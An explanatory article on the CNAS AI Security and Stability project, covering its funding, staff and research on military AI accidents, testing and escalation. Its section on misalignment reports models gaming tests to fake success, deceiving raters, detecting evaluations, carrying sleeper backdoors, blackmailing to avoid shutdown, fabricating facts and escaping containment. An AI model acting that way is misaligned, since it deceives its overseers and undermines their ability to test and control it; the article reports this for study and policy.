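# The CNAS AI Safety and Stability Project and the Risks of Military AI

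## What the project is, who runs it and who pays for it

The AI Safety and Stability project researches the dangers of artificial intelligence in military and other national security uses. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank founded in 2007, launched the project in August 2022 and renamed it AI Security and Stability in late 2025. Since November 2026, CNAS has presented its AI research under a new body, the AI Policy Lab. The Hewlett Foundation described CNAS as bipartisan and said former senior officials of both parties led its work, in *Center for a New American Security*, its record of a $1 million grant from 2016. CNAS researchers publish reports, brief officials and testify to Congress.

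At the launch, CNAS (2022) named three lines of work. The first was to anticipate and prevent catastrophic AI failures. The second was assurance at the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), meaning the procedures the military uses to check that an AI system is safe and secure enough to use. The third was compute governance, which aims to steer AI development by controlling the specialized chips it needs. Paul Scharre, then CNAS's director of studies, explained the reasoning by calling AI "powerful but brittle". A brittle system does well in conditions like those of its training but fails abruptly when conditions change, as they do in war, often because an enemy changes them on purpose.

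The "stability" in the project's name refers to international stability, in which rival states have little reason to start a war and little chance of stumbling into one. An accident is harm from an AI system that does something its operators did not intend, such as an armed drone boat that mistakes a fishing vessel for a warship and fires. (CNAS treats unauthorized use, where the system works but the wrong person directs it, as a separate problem.) Inadvertent escalation is the growth of a crisis or war that no leader decided to expand. If the fishing vessel were Chinese, for example, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the shot and retaliate. Confidence-building measures, such as notification, transparency or a hotline, lower the risk of unintended war without banning a weapon. In *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, an interview in Harvard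 International Review, Scharre said the key question was where the United States, Russia and China had any room to agree on such measures.

By 1 November 2025, the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*, listed two lines of work in addition to the original three, one on Chinese decision-making and one on Russian. CNAS wanted to close what it saw as a significant gap in American understanding of how China's People's Liberation Army might use AI. Russia had already shown that it was willing to field automated systems even when they perform poorly, and CNAS asked how that affects stability between Russia and the United States.

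### From International Stability to the AI Policy Lab

The predecessor of the 2022 project was CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project*, a two-year effort supported by a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. One of its commissioned papers appeared in the autumn of 2019, just before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. Other papers dealt with machine learning in nuclear communications, inputs that an enemy designs to fool an AI system, and AI that learns to deceive. CNAS said it feared a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which states cut corners because they expect their rivals to. That concern carried over into the 2022 project, as did a 2021 report by Michael Horowitz and Scharre on confidence-building measures.

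"Safety" in the project's name most likely changed to "Security" in November 2025. The web page still used the old name on 1 November and seems to have used the new one by the end of the month. On 18 December, CNAS (2025) announced three new hires and used the new name without comment.

CNAS rewrote the project's mission when it changed the name. The old mission statement began with the weaknesses of AI technology and the ways in which one country's military choices unsettle another's. The new one, on the page *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, begins with the speed of AI progress and the competition with China. It replaces a line on catastrophic failures with one on dangerous capabilities in cyber operations, biological weapons, nuclear stability and finance, which also covers misalignment (a gap between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users intended)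 and loss of control over AI agents. The stated aim of compute governance is now to preserve US advantage. A new line covers the economic tools Washington can use to influence where AI spreads. The new statement drops the line on Russia and no longer mentions norms or confidence-building measures, which the old one had named among the remedies. CNAS now promises more generally to study how the United States and its allies can reduce risks in the relationship with China. The work on military testing remains nearly unchanged.

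The change is partly a shift from safety to competition, but the new statement also includes two safety subjects that the old one lacked, misalignment and loss of control. The larger shift is in the kind of AI system CNAS worries about. In 2022 it emphasized systems that break. *Off Target*, a CNAS working paper from March 2026, argues that AI's use in national security has so far been limited by lack of ability, and that as models improve, the limit will be whether anyone can trust them.

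CNAS launched the AI Policy Lab on 10 November 2026, calling it "a major expansion" of its AI work in a release carried by Targeted News Service. According to CNAS's *AI Policy Lab*, the new body combines the think tank's technology, defense, regional and economic expertise and brings companies, researchers and officials together in workshops. It is hard to establish whether the project still exists within the Lab. In December 2026 the site menu around CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, one of the Lab's reports, listed the Lab but not the project. The old name appears once on the Lab's page, in the job title of Maria Dooling, "Associate Fellow, AI Security and Stability". Probably the Lab has absorbed the project, and her title is either left over from it or reflects which grant pays for her post. There is no trace of a separate unit with its own director, though the project's staff lists suggest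 it was hardly a separate unit before.

### The people

Scharre has been the project's public lead throughout. According to his official CNAS biography, *Paul Scharre*, he was an Army Ranger and then a policy official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the group that drafted the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. He has since written two books on military AI, *Army of None* and *Four Battlegrounds*. He ran the Technology and National Security Program from 2017 until CNAS (2021) announced his promotion to vice president and director of studies. He is now executive vice president.

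Most of the people working under him came from other CNAS programs. At the launch, CNAS drew on five: Technology and National Security, Defense, Indo-Pacific Security, Transatlantic Security, and Energy, Economics, and Security. The project's page listed twelve people in November 2025, but only two had the project in their job title: Michael Depp, a research associate, and Noah Greene, a research assistant who had already left. Josh Wallin works in the Defense Program, which Stacie Pettyjohn directs, and Jacob Stokes works in Indo-Pacific Security. Caleb Withers works in Technology and National Security and previously held policy jobs in the New Zealand government, according to the author's note in *Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025).

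The project's staff has changed a good deal. Bill Drexel, who wrote *Promethean Rivalry* and co-wrote *Catalyzing Crisis*, two of the project's major reports, was a "former fellow" by November 2025. Liam Epstein joined the project as a research assistant that December, and a year later neither Epstein nor Depp was among the resident experts on the CNAS site. Dooling came from arms control. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Maria Dooling* describes her research there on AI and nuclear nonproliferation.

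The project's boundaries are therefore unclear. In March 2025 the Defense Program began its own initiative on AI in future warfare. CNAS (2025) announced it without making it part of the project, although the subjects overlap heavily. A CNAS report on military AI may belong to the project, to a program, or to both.

### The grants

The only funder CNAS credits for the project itself is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It recommends grants for the foundation Good Ventures to make, and it listed all the grants below under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI.

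| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | $24,350 | Planning possible projects on AI governance |
| October 2020 | $116,744 | Work by Paul Scharre on AI and security |
| September 2021 | $101,187 over 18 months | Working group on confidence-building measures for military AI |
| July 2022 | $5,149,398 over three years | AI policy and governance |
| June 2025 | $8,324,325 over three years | AI policy and governance |

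Open Philanthropy first made two small grants in the same month, for some planning and for Scharre's own research, under the heading *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. Its 2021 grant supported a group of technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. The July 2022 grant, made a month before the launch, was about twenty times as large as those three together. Open Philanthropy first listed it at $4,816,710; the higher figure comes from Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*, which notes a revision in April 2024. Good Ventures describes the latest grant as a follow-up to the 2022 support. The project's name appears in neither of the two large grants, so some of the money may have gone to other AI work at CNAS.

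The five grants total about $13.7 million, which is a lot for an organization of CNAS's size. Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofit tax filings, puts CNAS's total revenue at $14.4 million in the year to September 2023. The 2022 grant, spread evenly over its term, came to about 12 percent of that per year. The 2025 grant is worth nearly $2.8 million a year, or a fifth of the $13.8 million operating budget that Impala's *Center for a New American Security Inc* reports for 2024. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, also based on tax filings, lists Good Ventures as the largest recorded grantmaker to CNAS between 2019 and 2024. Those filings cover grants from foundations and other nonprofits, but not funding from companies or governments.

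Other foundations have paid for closely related work, so at least the diplomatic side does not depend on a single donor. Grantable's list includes $100,000 from Founders Pledge in 2023 for a study of an international "autonomous incidents agreement", and the same amount from the Carnegie Corporation of New York for unofficial talks on AI among experts from nuclear-armed states. In June 2024 Carnegie recorded a further two-year grant in *Center for a New American Security*, partly to continue such talks with China and Russia on military AI.

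### Does the money bias the work?

Critics of CNAS have mostly criticized a different source of its money, weapons companies. Northrop Grumman gave at least $500,000 in fiscal year 2020, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) ranked CNAS among the three foreign policy think tanks that received the most money from Pentagon contractors, and suggested that such funding might explain why so many think tanks backed the war the United States launched on Iran in February 2026. Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) asked whether CNAS publishes reports that directly promote its donors' interests.

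Quincy, which also publishes Responsible Statecraft, argues for a more restrained US military policy and disagrees with CNAS in many debates. That does not make its count wrong, but the inference from the count is weaker because contractors may give to people who already agree with them. Both complaints also concern CNAS as a whole, and the one from 2021 predates the AI project. Money from the defense industry does not guarantee favor at the Pentagon either. InfluenceWatch reports that in 2026 the Department of Defense announced limits on its ties with several think tanks, including CNAS, and barred service members from certain fellowships and graduate programs.

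Half of the 26 people listed on the Lab's page in November 2026 hold adjunct posts, including Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at the AI developer Anthropic. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub 2026), describes industry leaders taking a growing part in policy on the testing and oversight of technology in which they have a financial stake. The report does not single out CNAS, but it does cover Anthropic, which won a contract from the Pentagon in 2025 and then clashed with it over whether the company could forbid the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Sellitto therefore holds a title at an institution that analyzes a dispute involving his employer. CNAS lists his employer next to his name, and an adjunct title does not prove that he influenced any report.

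*Off Target* appeared soon after the dispute broke out, so it offers a small check on how CNAS treats Anthropic. CNAS traces the dispute partly to "divergent views" on reliability and alignment and does not take Anthropic's side. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes altered tests to make a failed coding task look like a success. However, much of its evidence is research that Anthropic itself published, so the paper is not independent scrutiny of the company.

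Any influence Open Philanthropy has would push the project toward alarm. It funds this work because it thinks advanced AI may be very dangerous, and a think tank that hopes for another grant has a reason to keep finding dangers. Open Philanthropy made a larger grant in June 2025, and by the end of the year the project's mission statement included misalignment and loss of control. That timing is consistent with the funder influencing the project, but equally consistent with the funder and the researchers both reacting to the same rapid progress in AI.

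CNAS answers such criticism by pointing to its funding guidelines, under which it keeps "sole editorial direction and control" over its work and makes this a written condition of every gift. It publishes its donors' names every year and refuses anonymous gifts, except some from individuals. It also takes no institutional positions, so each report represents only its authors' views. Cole Stevens, a CNAS spokesman, gave much the same reply to the Revolving Door Project, the watchdog group behind the 2021 criticism.

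These rules protect CNAS's conclusions from donors fairly well, but they do little to stop donors from choosing what it studies. The same guidelines commit CNAS to spending money as donors wish. A funder worried about catastrophic AI gets reports on catastrophic AI, which may all be entirely honest, while subjects that no donor cares about go unstudied.

Proof of bias would have to come from the reports and how CNAS produced them. The clearest evidence would be a draft that changed after a funder read it. Without that, a researcher could compare the project's recommendations with those of equally expert people without such funders, or check whether its authors avoid proposals that would cost a donor money, such as longer testing before the military buys a system. The mix of donors helps with these tests because contractors gain from fast purchases while Open Philanthropy funds work to promote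 caution, so an author often could not please both. The Revolving Door Project tried a similar comparison on energy policy, between CNAS and the Center for American Progress in the 2015 debate over US crude oil exports. Nobody appears to have done the same for the AI reports.

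## Accidents: how military AI fails and how it could be tested

The project's broadest account of AI accidents is CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers. They thought the debate over AI mixed up "catastrophic" and "existential" risks, so they ranked crises by how well states can respond to them. An emergency needs a local response, and a disaster needs a regional one. A catastrophe causes large-scale loss of life or economic damage and needs a response from the highest levels of the state, which at first either mismanage its effects or cannot manage them. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

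On this scale, the size of a crisis depends partly on how well a government handles it, so the same accident could be a disaster in one country and a catastrophe in a worse-run one. Drexel and Withers want national security officials to concentrate on catastrophes, which they consider less speculative than extinction and closer to problems the US government already works on, such as nuclear escalation and biological attack. In June 2024 they thought deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, had not yet clearly changed the risk of catastrophe in any one field. More recently, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

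Drexel and Withers sort the causes of AI catastrophes into four "dimensions". One is new capabilities, which can be dangerous even when the AI works as its users want, for example when it helps an attacker break the cyber defenses of a critical system. Another is technical failures, including brittleness and misalignment. Drexel gave Joe Webster the example of a weapon that mistakes a school for a bunker (*Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*).

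Other accidents come from integrating AI into complex systems, where people and machines affect each other. One common problem is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) found in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Their cases included Army and Navy air defense. In 2003 the Army's highly automated Patriot air defense system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. CNAS (2017) attributed those losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures, so better software alone might not have prevented them.

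The last dimension is the conditions in which people develop AI, such as competition, weak safety cultures and too little spending on safety research. A military example is the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which ranks the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment". Drexel and Withers expect most catastrophes to come from combinations of these causes. A targeting system that makes mistakes is much more dangerous if its operators trust it too much and their commanders rushed it into service.

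### The claim about China

Drexel and Withers also claim that AI catastrophes are especially likely to start in China. Drexel and his CNAS colleague Hannah Kelley had argued this a year earlier in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They compared China with the Soviet Union, where a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and a bungled official response led to the Chernobyl disaster while the superpowers worried about nuclear war.

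The argument has several premises. Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and some of its earlier attempts to speed up an industry, such as the Great Leap Forward, ended in tragedy. Countries that think they are slightly behind in a technology race take the greatest risks to catch up. The Chinese public puts little pressure on developers to be careful. Kelley told Webster that about four in five Chinese are more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with 35 percent of Americans. The Communist Party tends to mismanage accidents, as it did with COVID-19. It also censors news of them and punishes people who report them, so the country learns little from its mistakes.

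The premises about mismanagement and censorship are the best supported, but they concern what happens after an accident. Mismanagement and censorship make an accident in China more likely to become a catastrophe, especially on a scale that defines catastrophe partly by mismanagement. The premises are much weaker evidence that accidents are more likely to start there. Whether accidents start depends mainly on haste and carelessness, and Drexel and Withers list competitive pressure as a cause of accidents in general. *Off Target*, which Withers co-wrote, describes leading AI developers in a fierce contest for market share that makes it hard to divert staff and computing power to safety. The United States is also ahead in AI, so its developers and armed forces will often be the first to encounter a new hazard.

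Most of the Chinese examples come from public health, industry and science, so they are weak evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA). CNAS itself considers the PLA's use of AI poorly understood. Censorship also makes it hard for outsiders to compare accident rates. The evidence therefore supports the claim that China would handle an AI accident badly, but not the claim that it is more likely to have one. The first claim is enough to justify the report's recommendation that the US government plan for AI catastrophes abroad that could harm Americans.

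### Why AI is harder to test

Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, March 2025) covers test and evaluation, the military's process for checking whether a system works and is safe, both before and after fielding. Engineers can check what conventional software will do by tracing its explicit rules. A neural network learns its behavior from data and stores it in up to trillions of numbers, which nobody can read in the same way. Testers therefore have to watch what the system does, and they cannot try every combination of circumstances it might meet. Wallin expects that some combinations will always produce behavior nobody anticipated.

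AI also changes faster than the testing process can keep up with. At the report's launch, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalled that the services used to upgrade software every couple of years, which left time for several stages of tests. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he said AI may need updates within hours or days, because otherwise it becomes outdated and the enemy learns to corrupt it.

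Civilian research fills little of the gap. The number of studies that benchmark language models rose from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025, but only about 2 percent of them concerned defense, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*. Most of those covered text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, and few covered the situations a drone or a targeting system would face.

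Wallin's recommendations are mostly about getting the right people and information together early. He wants the Department of Defense to:

- agree on the characteristics that mark out AI systems with new testing problems;
- write contracts that make companies share more about how they designed a system;
- place operators with developers early, and keep both talking to testers;
- make systems explain themselves to operators from the outset;
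- turn its principles of responsible AI into measures that testers can check;
- provide common simulation tools that someone has validated; and
- extend its rules on test safety to AI and autonomous systems.

The case for involving operators early predates modern AI. In 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot battery to miss an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Ding (2024) explains that technical specialists already knew of the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without a reboot. Ding blames the gap between the Army's users and its software contractors, which someone who had watched a crew at work might have closed.

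Wallin's own example was a dogfighting program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In simulation, the software easily beat a human pilot. Engineers then put it into a real aircraft with a test pilot on board who could switch it off. The pilots soon did, because of many of the new maneuvers that had excited the developers in simulation. Wallin concluded that developers need to work with operators long before the final tests. It is unclear whether the maneuvers were unsafe or the pilots just disliked them, but either way the simulation had not measured something that mattered in the air.

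The program later did better. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during its dogfights over Edwards Air Force Base in California, so Wallin was probably describing earlier flights. In further tests, the same aircraft, a heavily modified F-16 called the X-62, made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed jet in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The program is therefore stronger evidence that simulation is insufficient than that AI cannot fly safely.

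### When two drones disagree

A system can also pass its own tests and then fail when used alongside other systems. Wallin's next report, CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), opens with a fictional case set in eastern Europe in 2035. A surveillance drone spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees. A commander sends two loitering munitions from different manufacturers. These are drones that circle an area until they dive onto a target. One identifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, while the other identifies it with equal confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming has cut both off from their operators, their batteries are running low and the vehicle is about to move.

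The drones could rely on the surveillance drone, which may have the best sensors. They could also call off the strike if there is any doubt, or each could follow its own logic. Testing either drone alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because such a test measures how often that drone is right, not what the pair does when one is wrong.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each drone tells tanks from friendly carriers correctly 95 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree about 9.5 percent of vehicles (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If each may strike on its own judgment, at least one will attack a friendly carrier 9.75 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²), nearly twice the error rate of a single drone. If they strike only when both see a tank, that falls to 0.25 percent (0.05²), but they let 9.75 percent of real tanks go. Each drone scores 95 percent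 on its own test in either case. (Real errors would not be fully independent, since good camouflage could fool both.)

Human crews can often sort out such conflicts through training, intuition and a quick conversation, but autonomous systems, even those from different companies, need instructions in advance (CNAS, 2025). Even with a working radio link, the drones could exchange their assessments and still disagree. Wallin classifies the conflicts that can arise between autonomous systems and places the systems on a "system interoperability continuum" by how well they work together.

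Wallin's main remedy is behavioral standards, which would cover how machines act around each other, including how they stay out of each other's way and line of fire, much as shared procedures do for human operators. Existing technical standards mostly cover how machines communicate. In the drone example, a behavioral standard could require every munition to hold fire if any other identified the target as friendly. He also wants testers to certify that systems are compatible, and developers to use common simulation tools so that they notice conflicts early.

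A shared rule could be exploited, however, because an enemy who learned that a single doubt cancels a strike would need to fool only one drone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) instead proposes a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. The advocacy group argues that autonomy is most useful in conditions, such as lost communications, where AI is also most fragile and a human is least able to step in. In Wallin's scenario, which fits that description, a strict version of the group's rule would probably have stopped the strike, and the tank, if it was one, would have escaped.

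### Capable systems with the wrong goal

All these tests rely on a system behaving much as it will in war. In *Off Target*, CNAS researchers Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu explain why a misaligned model might not. One of their examples is an AI agent trained to cross obstacle courses to reach a coin, which was always at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, and during training both goals produced the same behavior. Another example is a robotic arm that was trained with human feedback to grasp objects. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that the people watching thought it had grasped the object when it hadn't.

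This changes the project's earlier view that accidents result from brittleness, which better technology should reduce. A misaligned system may remain fully competent but use its abilities for the wrong purpose. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, improving it may only make it better at finding them. Its errors may also add up, because it keeps working toward the same wrong goal and may resist correction. Misalignment and brittleness still overlap, since changed conditions can expose both, as they did with the agent's mistake about the coin. *Catalyzing Crisis* had already listed alignment among the technical problems.

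Some models can also detect when they are being tested. In some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. It misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness. A good score may therefore be weak evidence of how such a model behaves in use. Anthropic researchers also trained "sleeper" models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training. The experiment shows that tests can miss such behavior, but it doesn't show that the behavior is common, because the researchers planted it.

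The most dramatic evidence comes from the least realistic conditions, an experiment in which leading models often resorted to blackmail after they read a company's emails, learned of an executive's affair and faced being shut down. Withers, Kim and Chiu accept the criticism that such scenarios are contrived, and they note that models have behaved worse in experiments than in actual use. But they also cite evidence that in conversations representative of real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes invented facts and citations that its own written reasoning contradicted.

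*Off Target* argues that military use makes misalignment more likely. The changing conditions of war could expose hidden misalignment. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, while armed forces need some secrecy, deception and violence, but only with proper authorization. Stories about military AI turning on its operators may even influence models trained on them. The argument is plausible, but as the paper acknowledges, there has been little research on whether military settings change how models behave.

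Withers, Kim and Chiu worry most about two cases that might be impossible to reverse. A model could copy itself to computers outside its operators' control, or it could pass its faults on to successors it helps build. They judged that, as recently as 2025, models lacked the skills to escape reasonably secure systems. Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken containment by July 2026, and later CNAS work discusses that year's containment failures.

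The paper recommends that agencies run exercises that assume a model is working against them, with a human team playing the model, to see whether their safeguards would catch it. Agencies should also build test environments realistic enough that a model cannot easily tell it is being tested, and buy from at least two independent developers so that they can use one model to check another. Developers should be able to prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets. Withers, Kim and Chiu also want public funding for alignment research, more government experts, independent evaluators and a reserve of outside specialists with security clearances.

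They warn government buyers against rejecting every model that displays bad reasoning, because developers might then train models to hide it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can sometimes catch a plan to deceive there. Outside CNAS, Apollo Research had already asked the Pentagon, in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), to take account of misalignment when it checks AI models.

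### The cost of delay

Testing delays weapons that soldiers need now, and the delay could lose a war if China fields its systems sooner. Shanahan answered this concern at the launch of *Safe and Effective*. He said that if the military fields systems too fast out of fear of China, it will discover in battle that they do not work as intended, while the enemy tries to make them fail.

Some delay is avoidable. Shanahan suggested that in wartime, specially qualified people in combat units could test updates themselves instead of sending them back to a central facility. Wallin, who worries about both too much process and too little, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an AI system for personnel paperwork should not go through the same tests as a weapon. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the Pentagon considers modern testing crucial to getting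 equipment to troops faster, but its policies need updating to support that.

Shanahan's reply is a convincing argument against skipping tests altogether, but it does not settle how much testing is enough. Neither he nor Wallin compares the losses from a month's delay with the losses a month of testing would prevent. The balance will differ for a drone that Ukraine needs this week and one the United States is buying for a war that may never come. In peacetime there is more time to test, and an accident could do more than destroy equipment or kill friendly troops. A Lawfare article (2023) carried by CNAS warned that accidents with poorly tested autonomous systems could escalate a conflict.

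## Escalation, and agreements with China to prevent it

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre explain how such an accident could grow into a war. Several of the report's proposals recur in later CNAS work on China.

### How a war could start by mistake

One danger is combat too fast for people to control, which some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". This could happen even if no government wants it, because if one side's machines fire faster than a human can approve a shot, the other side must let its own machines fire without approval or accept losing. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another Washington think tank, described the same pressure in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021).

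Algorithms that react to each other can also get out of control without any malfunction. Horowitz and Scharre cite a harmless case from Amazon, where two sellers' pricing programs each set a price based on the other's until a book about flies cost $23,698,655.93. A similar loop between two fleets could turn a warning shot into a battle before any officer had read the first report.

Machines may also misunderstand what their commanders want. A ship's captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can ignore it if it stops making sense. An autonomous system follows its programming, so a leader who sends one into a crisis has fixed its responses in advance, even for situations nobody foresaw. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. That is no longer true of the best language models,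 though it may still be true of the simpler software in many drones. The better systems may not act on what they understand, which is the problem of misalignment that *Off Target* describes.

No one can call back a machine that has lost radio contact, either. If leaders agree on a ceasefire, the machine may keep attacking and wreck the truce. Human troops have also fought on after a peace agreement, as British and American forces did at the Battle of New Orleans, because news of the signed treaty traveled slowly.

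Even when a machine works perfectly, the other side may not know whether national leaders ordered its attack, a local commander did, or nobody did. It could then start a war by retaliating for an accident, or invite another attack by excusing a deliberate one.

Horowitz and Scharre concede that human forces also lose contact and act without permission, so AI mostly makes old problems worse. Rivals may misjudge each other's strength as more military power comes to depend on software, which they cannot count as they count tanks. But AI could also ease this problem by helping them sift intelligence, and Horowitz and Scharre do not predict which effect will be larger.

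### A race to the bottom

Horowitz and Scharre thought fears of an "AI arms race" were overblown. AI is a general-purpose technology, like computers or the combustion engine, and in 2021 military spending on it was still modest. Armed forces seemed to be adopting it much as they had adopted earlier information technology.

They feared a "race to the bottom" on safety. Such a race can reinforce itself, because each side sees the other's shortened tests as proof that it was right to hurry. Both sides can end up with weapons they don't trust. The pressure to rush is greatest just before and during wars. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured in time.

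Armed forces have a strong reason to resist a race to the bottom, since they want weapons that work. Horowitz and Scharre's claim about spending is now out of date. By November 2026, Lonergan (2026) was describing fierce competition in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, and President Trump had said that "whoever wins AI wins". But mutual suspicion is enough to cause a race to the bottom, whatever the budgets, and the Pentagon's decision to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" is the kind of choice Horowitz and Scharre warned about.

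In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models run simulated countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. One objection is that no responsible military would put a general-purpose model in charge without training it for the task or having a human approve its decisions. The reply is that competition may make armed forces less responsible, and that the Pentagon already buys commercial models. The experiment is a good reason not to put such a model in command. But we can learn little from it about how often a tested system under human supervision would escalate, and the models are now several generations old.

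### The measures and their drawbacks

Horowitz and Scharre turned to confidence-building measures partly because they did not expect states to give up military AI. At the 2021 event, Horowitz said there had never been arms control for electricity. In the report, they offer the measures as ideas to study rather than firm recommendations, and they acknowledge the possible drawbacks of each.

| Risk | Measure | Drawback |
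|---|---|---|
| States rush untested AI into service | Public commitments to testing, openness about the process, shared standards | A rival's weapons may become more reliable |
| Autonomous systems clash in disputed areas | An "autonomous incidents agreement" with rules of behavior, notification and perhaps a hotline | A state may gain by breaking the rules |
| Outsiders cannot tell how far a machine acts on its own | Marking systems by autonomy, with paint, lights, flags or radio signals | Marks can deceive, and levels of autonomy are hard to define |
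| Machines meet where tension is highest | Areas off limits to autonomous systems | Staying out may look like giving up a territorial claim |
| A malfunction launches a nuclear weapon | Human control of every launch decision | A state gives up automatic retaliation, which it may want if it fears losing its leaders |
| A crewless bomber or submarine malfunctions, or an enemy hacks it, with nuclear weapons aboard | No uncrewed nuclear launch platforms | A state gives up craft that could stay aloft or hidden for long periods |

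The drawback of testing standards appears only if the standards succeed. Washington could limit it by describing how it organizes tests without revealing technical methods, much as it promotes legal reviews of new weapons but keeps its own reviews private. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether a rival with unreliable AI is worse than one with reliable AI. The answer probably depends on how likely war is, because an erratic Chinese drone endangers everyone nearby during tense peacetime encounters at sea, but the United States would want it to fail in a war.

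None of these measures would bring back a vessel that has lost contact, and they do little about the speed of combat. At the same event, Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research raised a more direct remedy, automated "tripwires", which are built-in limits meant to stop a system from escalating by itself. The National Security Commission on AI, a body appointed by Congress, had suggested them, and Vignard thought some maritime systems would be good early candidates.

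Human control of nuclear launch looks like the easiest promise to make. Toner had called it a "no brainer", and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on it in 2024. The case against it rests on deterrence. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated "dead hand", called Perimeter, to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Leaders who trust such a system can wait when a warning is ambiguous, but without it they might launch in response to a false alarm. Horowitz and Scharre still see little downside in the promise for a country like the United States, which wants human control for its own reasons and would lose little if another signatory cheated.

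A human in charge can still believe a machine's false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a computer warning of an American attack, but an officer who trusted the computer more might have believed it. Noah Greene used Petrov's case to call for an agreement led by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2023). Michael Depp and Scharre took a more mixed view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024). They thought AI could make nuclear war less likely by improving early warning and helping a country's forces survive a first strike, as long as its operators kept using their own judgment.

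### Two vessels in disputed waters

To judge the proposed incidents agreement, suppose the United States and China each send an armed autonomous vessel into waters that China claims. Both countries have declared what Horowitz and Scharre call a "shoot-second posture", under which a vessel fires only if the other side fires first. The vessels meet when neither has a link to its operators.

If both sides follow the rule and read the situation correctly, neither fires. They don't need to trust each other's goodwill, because each knows that an attack will bring return fire. Horowitz and Scharre compare such a declaration to announcing that you will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same, which works if everyone mainly wants to avoid a crash.

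Neither navy can check the other's code, because a government would not hand it over, an update could change it overnight, and a neural network would be unreadable anyway. But radar, cameras and satellites can record how close a vessel came, whether it blocked another's path and often who fired first. An agreement can therefore work without inspections if its rules describe visible acts, such as staying 500 meters away, instead of requiring vessels to "behave cautiously."

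However, a vessel that behaves well in peacetime could still have a hidden instruction to attack on the first day of a war. The rule also does not protect against mistakes. If the Chinese vessel misidentifies a flare as a missile, it will fire in response, and the American vessel, which has actually been fired on, will shoot back. Both will have followed their programming, and each government will have a recording that seems to show the other side breaking the rule.

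A government could tell its vessel to retreat instead of shooting back, since nobody is aboard. That would make accidents less likely to escalate, but with no crew to resist, it could also invite theft. China seized a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016.

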